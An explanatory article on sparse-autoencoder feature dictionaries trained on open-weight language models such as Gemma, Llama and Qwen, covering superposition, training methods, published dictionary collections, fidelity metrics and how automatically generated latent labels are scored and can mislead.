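# What Feature Dictionaries Have and Have Not Revealed About Open-Weight Language Models

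## What is a feature dictionary, and why train one on an open-weight model?

A feature dictionary is a list of directions learned from the internal activity of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing the model represents, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge, or an error in a piece of code. Dictionaries belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its output. Those workings depend on the model's weights, millions or billions of numbers that are set by training rather than by hand, and nobody knows how the finished model predicts text so well. Most public work on dictionaries uses open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and Google's Gemma family is the usual choice.

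### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that update a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current token's stream, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward block computes many weighted sums of the stream's numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and adds a mixture of the results back to the stream. A neuron is one of these sums after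 the nonlinear function has been applied.

Information moves only forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's vector at "bar" is the same in both sentences because the words that show which meaning is intended come later.

The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that write to it. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model used throughout this literature, the stream has 2,304 numbers per token, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). A single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is a hundred times its number of dimensions.

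Reading a model neuron by neuron mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer and found a neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When the same team looked for a neuron that tracked Arabic script, the closest match responded to a mix of non-English languages. The coordinates of the residual stream are no better as units. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically, so no single coordinate is special.

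### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

Feature dictionaries rest on two hypotheses about where a model's meaningful units are. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is that feature's direction. The classic example is that the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) separates a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are linear, from a strong version, in which all are. Successes with simple linear tools support the weak version, but the strong version is false for at least some models.

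The superposition hypothesis adds that a model uses more directions than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more if they can overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in tiny networks that had to compress several features into a few numbers and then recover them. When a network had two numbers to represent five features that were always active, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it kept them all, arranged as a regular pentagon. Rarity helps because rare features are seldom active together and so seldom interfere. The nonlinear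 step at the output also helps by cutting off weak interference, and a purely linear network never benefits from superposition.

That proves superposition can happen in networks built to make it likely. Researchers still dispute whether it is the right account of a full-sized language model, and some argue for other units of analysis.

### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, the directions are there to be found, and the standard tool for the search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network with an encoder and a decoder. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the paper behind a large public set of dictionaries for Gemma 2, write it as

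f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x of n numbers into a much longer list f(x), whose entries are never negative and nearly all zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by its own direction, then adds the results and a constant vector to get x̂, an approximation of x. These directions are the columns of the matrix W_dec, and together they form the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues call each entry a latent and keep the word "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which assumes that the latents match what the model represents.

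The function σ does the silencing. The first SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Later designs keep only the K largest values, or give each latent its own threshold, as the JumpReLU dictionaries of Gemma Scope do. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on f(x))

where the penalty is either the number of active latents or the sum of their strengths. The coefficient λ sets the exchange rate. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the trade: a high λ silences more latents and loses information, while a low λ rebuilds x well from a crowd of latents that are harder to interpret. Penalising strengths also opens a loophole, since the SAE could make every strength tiny and every direction long. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, close it by multiplying each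 strength by the length of its direction.

Sparsity makes the search possible. There are infinitely many ways to write 2,304 numbers as a mixture of 16,000 directions, and the penalty favours mixtures that use few directions. Finding the sparsest mixture exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues gave a reason to avoid very strong algorithms, which might recover features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder is built much like a feed-forward block, so the model can plausibly extract whatever the encoder can.

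No term in the loss measures meaning, and none measures what the model goes on to do with x.

A case small enough for pencil and paper shows how the reading succeeds and how it fails. Take two dimensions and three directions of length 1, spaced 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Elhage and colleagues note in their work on toy models that this triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions. If the encoder uses these same directions and adds no constants, each latent applies ReLU to the dot product of x with its own direction. The dot product of any two different directions is −1/2.

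For the input 2·d₂, the raw readings are (−1, 2, −1). ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so f(x) = (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2·d₂ exactly. For the input d₁ + d₂, the raw readings for latents 1 and 2 are both 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and the reading for latent 3 is −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The result is f(x) = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right latents are active, but interference has halved their strengths, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be.

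Different encoder weights would not fix this. For latent 1 to read d₁ at full strength when d₂ is also active, its weights must give 1 on d₁ and 0 on d₂. Because the three directions sum to zero, those weights must give −1 on d₃, so the latent outputs zero whenever d₁ and d₃ occur together. The scheme still works on most tokens because features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, only about one in a hundred of the tokens with any active feature has more than one.

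### How much of the activation survives

Papers describe a dictionary by its width, meaning the number of latents, and by its L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Two further numbers measure fidelity. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) gives the usual formula for the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

A reconstruction error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Researchers also measure the rise in the model's loss. They run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation x with its reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

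Reconstructions with a similar fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can raise the model's loss by different amounts. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly the same for reconstructions of the residual stream and of a single block's output, but the loss rose more for the stream. Their explanation is that later layers receive all their input through the stream, while a single block contributes only a small part of it.

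*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports measurements that give a feel for the scale. They come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with JumpReLU dictionaries, and show the rise in loss:

| L0 (approximate) | Width 4,096 | Width 16,384 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.579 | 0.450 | 0.378 |
| 40 | 0.365 | 0.280 | 0.241 |
| 640 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The loss is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gives the correct token, so a rise of 0.45 means the geometric mean of that probability falls by more than a third, which is a lot of damage for one layer. Widening the dictionary helps when L0 is low, though many of the added latents go unused. At an L0 of 19, 62% of the latents in the narrowest dictionary fired at least once on the evaluation text, compared with 22% in the widest. Letting more latents fire helps far more. With about 640 active latents, the damage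 almost vanishes, but a token described by 640 latents is hardly easier to interpret than the original 2,304 numbers.

Neither fidelity nor sparsity establishes whether a dictionary is good. Lieberum and colleagues (2024) wrote that the field had no agreed measure of quality, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote the same in *Gemma Scope 2*, the follow-up for the Gemma 3 models.

### Reading and editing activations

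Three operations recur in nearly every experiment on dictionaries. The first is linear probing. A linear probe is a classifier that reads a concept off an activation x with one weighted sum, w·x + b. Training uses labelled examples, such as truthful and untruthful sentences, to find the w that best separates them, so a probe can only find concepts that someone thought to label. A probe also detects only correlation. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a concept may be readable from an activation even if the model doesn't use it. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a large set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

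Ablation means removing a component to see what changes. Bricken and colleagues ablated a latent that fired on Arabic script. They ran the model up to the feed-forward block, subtracted the latent's contribution, and then ran the rest of the model. The probabilities of the Arabic tokens in the text dropped, while the probability of the full stop, which other scripts share, went up.

Steering pushes the other way, by holding a latent at a value the experimenter picks. The version that Jørgensen and Hansen use first computes the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. It then fixes latent j at a value α, decodes, and adds e back. Because the decoder is only a weighted sum, all the other terms cancel and the edited activation is

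x_new = x + (α − f_j(x)) · d_j

So steering with a latent amounts to adding a multiple of one direction, and setting α = 0 ablates the latent. If the error were not added back, every edit would also cause the damage shown in the table above, and nobody could tell that damage apart from the effect of changing the latent.

The triangle example shows that even a clean edit can mislead. On the input d₁ + d₂, latent 1 has a value of 0.5, so ablating it subtracts 0.5·d₁ and leaves 0.5·d₁ + d₂. Latent 1 is now exactly zero, but half of d₁ is still in the activation, and latent 2 has risen from 0.5 to 0.75 even though the edit didn't target it.

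### What downloadable weights allow

An API typically lets customers send text to a model and get text back, perhaps with the probabilities of a few tokens. None of the operations above is possible with that access alone. Researchers who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, where they can record every activation at every layer and overwrite activations in the middle of a run.

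Training on an open-weight model also lets outsiders check the work. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and showed that the method works at that scale, which had been an open question. But the model was proprietary, so they withheld its size and left the units off some plots, and no one outside the company could rerun the experiments. Lieberum and colleagues say they released dictionaries for an open model partly because results on closed models are harder for others to build on.

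Researchers have done this checking on Gemma 2. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, had ranked SAEs below simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen took public Gemma 2 dictionaries, used human-tagged forum posts to choose and label the latents, and got much stronger steering, though prompting the model still worked better. For most of the forums, the whole experiment runs within a day on one server of Nvidia H100 GPUs. Open weights also let people train rival dictionaries on the same activations and compare them directly. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* does this on Gemma 2 2B, comparing one SAE that works at many sparsity levels with separately trained SAEs of existing designs.

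### Describable, influential, or real

Much of the disagreement about dictionaries comes from confusing different claims about a latent. The most modest claim is that someone can write a short label that fits the text where the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity, and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade it on a scale from 0 to 3. A fitting label is weak evidence on its own. Sharkey and colleagues point to work in which arbitrarily chosen directions also received plausible explanations. They also cite a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

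A stronger claim is that the latent affects output in a way that fits its label. This needs separate evidence because an SAE trains only on activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the text that the network never uses, so they treat downstream effects as an independent check. Besides ablating their Arabic latent, they held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the continuations changed in a way consistent with its label. However, an effect on output is easier to produce than it seems, because later layers read the stream through weighted sums. Pushing along any direction that overlaps with one the model uses will therefore change something.

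The most ambitious claim is that the latent is an internal variable, a quantity that the model computes and uses. A mechanistic explanation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, needs such variables. It must trace a behaviour to particular variables inside the model and the causal routes between them, build the whole out of parts, predict what happens on new examples, and be testable by intervention. Bricken and colleagues declined to take a side on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Templeton and colleagues showed specificity and influence for several latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, but wrote that they had no rigorous way to test whether their dictionary was faithful to the model's computation.

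Suppose a model keeps colour and shape as separate variables, and blue squares are common in its text. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two, so an SAE may learn a single "blue square" latent. SAEs have learned such false compounds in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues list whether this also happens in real models as an open problem. The latent would be easy to label, and steering with it would produce text about blue squares. But an interchange intervention, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another, would show that the latent combines two variables. Copying its value from a text about a blue square into a run about a red circle would change both colour and shape, and no setting of the latent would change the colour without also changing the shape.

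## Which dictionaries have been published, and how were they trained?

Following a behaviour through a model requires dictionaries at many layers. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the cost of training them was limiting research outside industry, and released Gemma Scope in response. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemma Scope as the first large open collection. Later collections cover Gemma 3, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. They differ in the layers they include, the text used in training and the rule that determines when a latent is active.

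### Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. Together they have more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. The collection covers the residual stream, the feed-forward block's output, and the attention heads' output at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model. Widths range from about 16,000 latents, available everywhere in the two smaller models, to about a million at a few layers.

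Each SAE was trained on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, and the whole project used more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Storage was a large part of the engineering. Activations for eight billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the project stored about 20 pebibytes in all. Lieberum and colleagues found this cheaper than running Gemma again for each new setting they wanted to try.

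Nearly all of these dictionaries come from base models, which have learned only to continue text. Most people use chat models, which developers make by training a base model further on conversations. To test whether base dictionaries still work on chat models, Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and rebuilt its activations, first with dictionaries trained on the base model and then with dictionaries trained on the chat model. The base dictionaries raised the model's loss only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did, although they left more of the variance in the activations unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly re-weights old features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. The comparison may favor the base dictionaries, because the chat dictionaries were trained on ordinary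 documents wrapped in chat formatting and not on real conversations.

### What Gemma Scope 2 covers

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, after it had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The collection covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. To build it, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained dictionaries with more than a trillion parameters in total.

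Every layer of these ten models has SAEs at the same three sites as before. Each site has four SAEs, one for each combination of width (16k or 262k latents) and L0 target (10 or 100). Four layers in each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a finer range, with widths of 16k, 64k and 262k, plus 1 million for the residual stream, and L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. The release also includes transcoders, which approximate a feed-forward block, and crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers at once.

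Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 262k latents and an L0 (the average number of active latents per token) of 30 to 60 for most work on the residual stream, and Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model card gives similar advice. Dictionaries with that L0 exist only at the four selected layers. Someone who needs every layer has to choose between an L0 of about 10 and an L0 of about 100.

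### Training a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary

Activations vary in size by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so McDougall and colleagues first divide each site's activations by a constant that makes their average squared length 1. The same settings then work throughout the model. After training, they build the scaling into the SAE's weights so that users can feed in raw activations.

The encoder computes a reading z for each latent and applies the JumpReLU function:

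JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Each latent has its own learned threshold θ. The sparsity term in the loss is based on the L0 penalty, λ · ‖f(x)‖₀, which penalises the number of active latents. Early SAEs penalised the latents' strengths instead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that this shrinks the strengths as well as making them sparse. Suppose only one latent is active, its direction has length 1, and its true strength is a. With a penalty on strength, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, and the best positive value is z = a − λ/2, which is always too low. With a penalty on the count, the loss is λ + (a − z)² for any positive z and a² for z = 0, so the best value is z = a when a is greater than √λ, and zero otherwise.

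The count is awkward to train with, however. Training depends on how the loss changes when θ moves slightly, but a slight move usually switches no latent on or off, so the measured slope is zero. McDougall and colleagues instead use a straight-through estimator, which in effect estimates the slope from the number of readings in a narrow band around the threshold, where a small move would have an effect. Lieberum and colleagues found that a wide band biases the estimate and gives poorer reconstructions, while a very narrow one makes the estimate so noisy that the thresholds fail to train. Both collections use a width of 0.001.

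In Gemma Scope, the researchers had to pick λ and then see what L0 came out. For Gemma Scope 2 they chose the L0 in advance, by replacing the penalty with a quadratic one around a target L*:

λ · (2/L*) · (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

With a target of 50 active latents, this penalty is 25λ when 25 are active, zero when 50 are, and 100λ when 100 are. At twice the target, it equals the ordinary L0 penalty but is four times as steep. Unlike the ordinary penalty, it pushes the count up when it is below the target. The coefficient λ rises from zero over the first 50,000 training steps, so early training mostly optimizes reconstruction.

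A further penalty discourages latents from firing too often. Lieberum and colleagues had found a cluster of extremely frequent latents in Gemma Scope, which are hard to label because they fire on so many kinds of text. A latent's frequency is its average on-or-off state across a batch, so the straight-through estimator makes it possible to penalise frequency directly during training. With an aggressive version of this penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

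That makes the dictionary tidier, and rarer latents scored slightly better on automatic tests of their labels. But the trainers chose to make latents rarer, so their rarity isn't a discovery about Gemma. If the model encodes something present on a third of all tokens, no single latent in such a dictionary can represent it fully.

Training also uses a Matryoshka loss, which requires smaller portions of the dictionary to rebuild the activation by themselves. For a select few SAEs there is then a short extra phase that takes the model's output into account, which the standard loss ignores. It minimises

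(MSE + α · β · KL) / (1 + β)

where MSE is the squared reconstruction error and KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The factor α rescales KL to the same size as MSE, so β sets their relative weight. This favours latents that matter to the model's predictions, though a dictionary could still preserve the output without dividing the activation up the way the model does.

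For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, had each Gemma chat model generate replies, and fine-tuned the base model's SAE on the resulting activations. Starting from the base SAE speeds up training and makes the two versions easy to compare, latent by latent. It also means that the SAE has to repurpose an existing latent to represent a feature that exists only in the chat model.

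### What the fidelity tests found

McDougall and colleagues measured fidelity on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each and published the results as curves, without a table of values. In the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, wider dictionaries and higher L0 both improved reconstruction but did not significantly affect how well automatic labels predicted where latents fire. As with Gemma 2, replacing the residual stream worsened the model's predictions more than replacing the output of a single block.

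These sequences came from pretraining text, so the curves don't measure how well the chat dictionaries reconstruct activations from conversations. A good curve also doesn't establish that a dictionary is good, since many different dictionaries could lose equally little information. The field still has no agreed measure of dictionary quality.

Studies also rank the sites differently. He et al. trained JumpReLU dictionaries on Qwen3 chat models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and found that attention outputs were the hardest to replace without worsening the model's performance. They read attention after the block's final linear step, whereas the Gemma teams read it before, and the dictionaries' widths and L0 values also differed. The disagreement may therefore come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

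### TopK and its variants

Many other collections use TopK, which keeps only the K largest readings for each token, so L0 is fixed in advance and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. The drawback is that a full stop gets as many latents as a technical term. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest readings across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. In ordinary use there is no batch to rank against, so researchers convert the rule into a fixed threshold, which makes the dictionary a JumpReLU dictionary.

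Comparisons have not shown any of these rules to be clearly best. In a study of Gemma 2 9B summarised by Lieberum and colleagues, human raters found latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally interpretable. Gated SAEs calculate separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B are mixed. Researchers can compare designs under matched conditions using Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), which offers seven types of SAE, each at three widths and six sparsity levels, for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M.

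The choice of K may matter more than the choice of rule. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when K was 20 but only 23.4% when K was 50. Nobody knows the right K for a real language model, and the published collections offer a few round values.

### Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and others

*Llama Scope* (He et al., 2024) presents 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It reports covering every layer at the same three sites as Gemma Scope, plus transcoders, and training on SlimPajama, a public dataset. Google and the Qwen team trained their dictionaries on proprietary text, so outsiders can download those dictionaries but cannot repeat the training exactly.

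EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* for the same Llama model. It trained these SAEs on about 8.5 billion tokens with a variant called MultiTopK, which lets users change the number of active latents after training. In an older set for Llama 3 8B, EleutherAI completed training only for layer 24 and uploaded early checkpoints for the other layers.

*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes a narrower release by Goodfire, an interpretability company. It includes one SAE at layer 50 of the 70B model, with an L0 of 121, and one at layer 19 of the 8B model, with an L0 of 91. Goodfire later released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* calls them the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model or for any model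 that large. One was trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics, both at layer 37. Few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each latent most strongly.

The broadest release of 2026 so far is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team. It covers only the residual stream, at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Only the 27-billion-parameter model is a chat model. The team used TopK with K set to 50 or 100, and added a secondary loss to reduce the number of latents that never fire. It also dropped activation vectors of extreme length, which mostly came from the first token of a text.

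He and colleagues, also mainly at Alibaba, trained dictionaries for three Qwen3 chat models to fill that gap. Unlike McDougall and colleagues, they trained on educational web text rather than on the models' own replies. In their 2026 paper, they promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

| Source | Models | Layers and sites | Widths | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; parts of 27B and 9B chat | All layers of 2B and 9B; residual, attention, feed-forward | 16k to 1M | JumpReLU |
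| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | All layers; residual, attention, feed-forward | 16k to 1M | JumpReLU |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | All layers; residual, attention, feed-forward | 32k, 128k | TopK |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual and feed-forward | 262k | MultiTopK |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One layer each | Not stated | Not stated |
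| Goodfire | DeepSeek R1 671B | One layer | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All layers; residual | 32k to 128k | TopK |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 chat 1.7B and 4B; part of 8B | All layers of 1.7B and 4B; residual, attention, feed-forward | 16k, 65k | JumpReLU |

Individual researchers have published dictionaries for newer models sooner than the large teams have. By mid-2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries, included David Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 7B, and Andy Arditi's BatchTopK SAEs for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family.

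### What Neuronpedia offers

Neuronpedia lets people study dictionaries without downloading anything. Each latent has a page, called a dashboard, with an automatically generated label and examples of text on which it fires. According to Neuronpedia's *Fall Update*, users can enter a prompt and see how strongly a chosen latent responds, or which latents respond most, in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model on the site at the time. The site also offers search across labels, steering, SAE evaluation results, data exports and a tool for tracing circuits. McDougall and colleagues built a demonstration there for Gemma Scope 2, using safety-relevant latents in the 27B chat model.

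Such a service makes it easy to check a claim about a particular latent, because anyone can look up the latent's number and try counterexamples. But it depends on somebody paying to run the models. Goodfire once had its own interface for steering Llama, but the company has deprecated both the demo and its API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

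### Where coverage is thin

Very large models have the least coverage. Goodfire has released dictionaries for a single layer each of Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1, which is enough to look for latents there but not to follow a computation from one layer to the next. The main obstacle is the computing time and storage required. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* reports that a first pass over one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, another very large model, required activations from 3 billion tokens, or about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting the activations at 100 tokens per second would take nearly a year.

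Few dictionaries have been published for smaller reasoning models either. A group at Fudan University released dictionaries with 32k latents for the residual stream of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, according to Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page. Ordinary web text may be a poor substitute for reasoning text when training such dictionaries, since Goodfire found that the latents active in R1 changed markedly between the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer.

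Languages other than English are another weak point, at least in the older collection, Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues tested it on different kinds of text, and it did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual set of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect it did poorly on Europarl because its training text was mostly English.

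## How does a learned feature get its label, and how often is the label right?

Training an SAE gives each latent a direction and a rule for when it is active, but no label. Some dictionaries have a million latents, too many for people to read through, so researchers use a language model to write the labels and then use a model to test them.

### From example texts to a score

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues showed a language model some passages on which a latent fires and some on which it doesn't, and asked what the latent responds to. They then gave a model the resulting label and a shuffled list of passages, and asked it to pick out the ones on which the latent fires. A label scores well if the model picks correctly.

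Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a more demanding version in a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind. Their labelling prompt contained the passages that activate the latent most, others from each quantile of activation strength, and random passages that don't activate it. The scoring model then estimated how strongly the latent fires on new passages, and the score was the rank correlation between its estimates and the true values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe other variants in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. In simulation, the scoring model estimates the latent's strength at a particular token, which takes a lot of compute and requires a capable model. In detection, it judges only whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the latent fires on a highlighted token.

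All of these scores depend not only on the latent but also on the prompts, the models and the choice of test passages. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights often score about as well as those trained on real language models, so a high average doesn't mean that a dictionary has captured something the language model learned.

### How a poor label can get a perfect score

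Suppose a collection of 10 million passages includes 10,000 about chess. A latent fires on 2,000 of these and on nothing else, and the labelling model labels it "chess". The test uses 50 passages on which the latent fires, all of them about chess, and 50 random passages on which it doesn't fire. Only 8,000 of the nearly 10 million passages in the second group are about chess, so a random 50 will include none of them about 96% of the time. When that happens, the label scores 100%, even though the latent misses four out of five passages about chess.

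The problem would show up if the passages on which the latent doesn't fire were more like those on which it does. In the human evaluation for *SAEExplainer* (2026), a method for writing labels, annotators see a label and two texts with similar meanings. The latent fires strongly on one text and not at all on the other. For the chess latent, both texts would be about chess, so the label "chess" wouldn't help annotators tell which one makes the latent fire.

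A label can also fit only the latent's strongest activations. Suppose the same latent fires weakly on 18,000 other passages that have nothing to do with chess. If both the labelling examples and the test passages come from the top tenth of activations, the label still scores 100%. If the 50 firing passages are sampled evenly from the whole range, only about five are about chess. The scoring model classifies those five correctly, along with the 50 passages on which the latent doesn't fire, for a score of 55%, when guessing would score about 50%. Sampling from every quantile, as Smith and colleagues do, reveals this error but not the false negatives.

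### Rare latents and frequent ones

McDougall and colleagues' finding that rarer latents are slightly easier to label affects how one should sum up a whole dictionary. The usual average counts every latent once. If sᵢ is the score of latent i's label, pᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which the latent fires, and M is the number of latents, the two options are

uniform average = (1/M) · Σ sᵢ

frequency-weighted average = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

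The weighted version averages label scores over all the firings in a text, so it reflects how good the labels are for someone reading the active latents on an ordinary passage.

Smith and colleagues describe a deliberately bad dictionary whose average label score is high when all latents count equally but close to zero when they are weighted by how often they fire. A small group of latents reconstructs the whole activation in an unreadable way, and every other latent fires on one particular pair of words. With the sizes of Gemma 2 2B and a 16k dictionary, 2,304 latents could have labels that score 0 and 14,080 could have labels that score 1, for a uniform average of 0.86. But if each unreadable latent fires on half of all tokens, about 1,152 of them are active at a time, alongside at most one word-pair latent, so the weighted average is below 0.001.

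The choice of average also mattered on real dictionaries. Smith and colleagues trained SAEs of several designs, each with 131,000 latents, on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but weighted averages showed that labels get worse as L0 rises for nearly all designs. Penalising frequent latents, as Gemma Scope 2 later did, tended to improve the weighted score. Smith and colleagues were unsure that this was progress, because the penalty might only split an unreadable latent into several rarer ones that are equally unreadable.

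The frequent latents may also represent real structure that nobody has learned to describe. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most latents active on more than 10% of tokens have a partner that points in the opposite direction and never fires at the same time. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE would need a pair like this to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

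### Does the latent fire when it should?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested directly for false negatives in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 short snippets on which it fires, mostly from its strongest activations, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it fires.

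The prompt deliberately omits the written label. In early trials, including the label made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the labels were often too general. Omitting it also helps distinguish a bad label from a latent that fires on only some of the relevant text. If the 2,000 passages in the chess example were all chess puzzles, GPT-4.1-mini would write more chess puzzles and the latent would probably fire on them. The only problem would be that the label "chess" is too broad. If the 2,000 were an arbitrary fifth of all chess writing, the latent would fire on about two of the ten new texts, and no rewording of the label would help.

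Their main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 2,061 latents they could evaluate, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9. Most of these were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Label score and sensitivity were weakly correlated, at 0.24.

Most of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent still looked to human annotators like texts that activate it. The annotators compared examples of each latent's firing with a further text, without knowing where that text came from. They rated 79% of the failed generated texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

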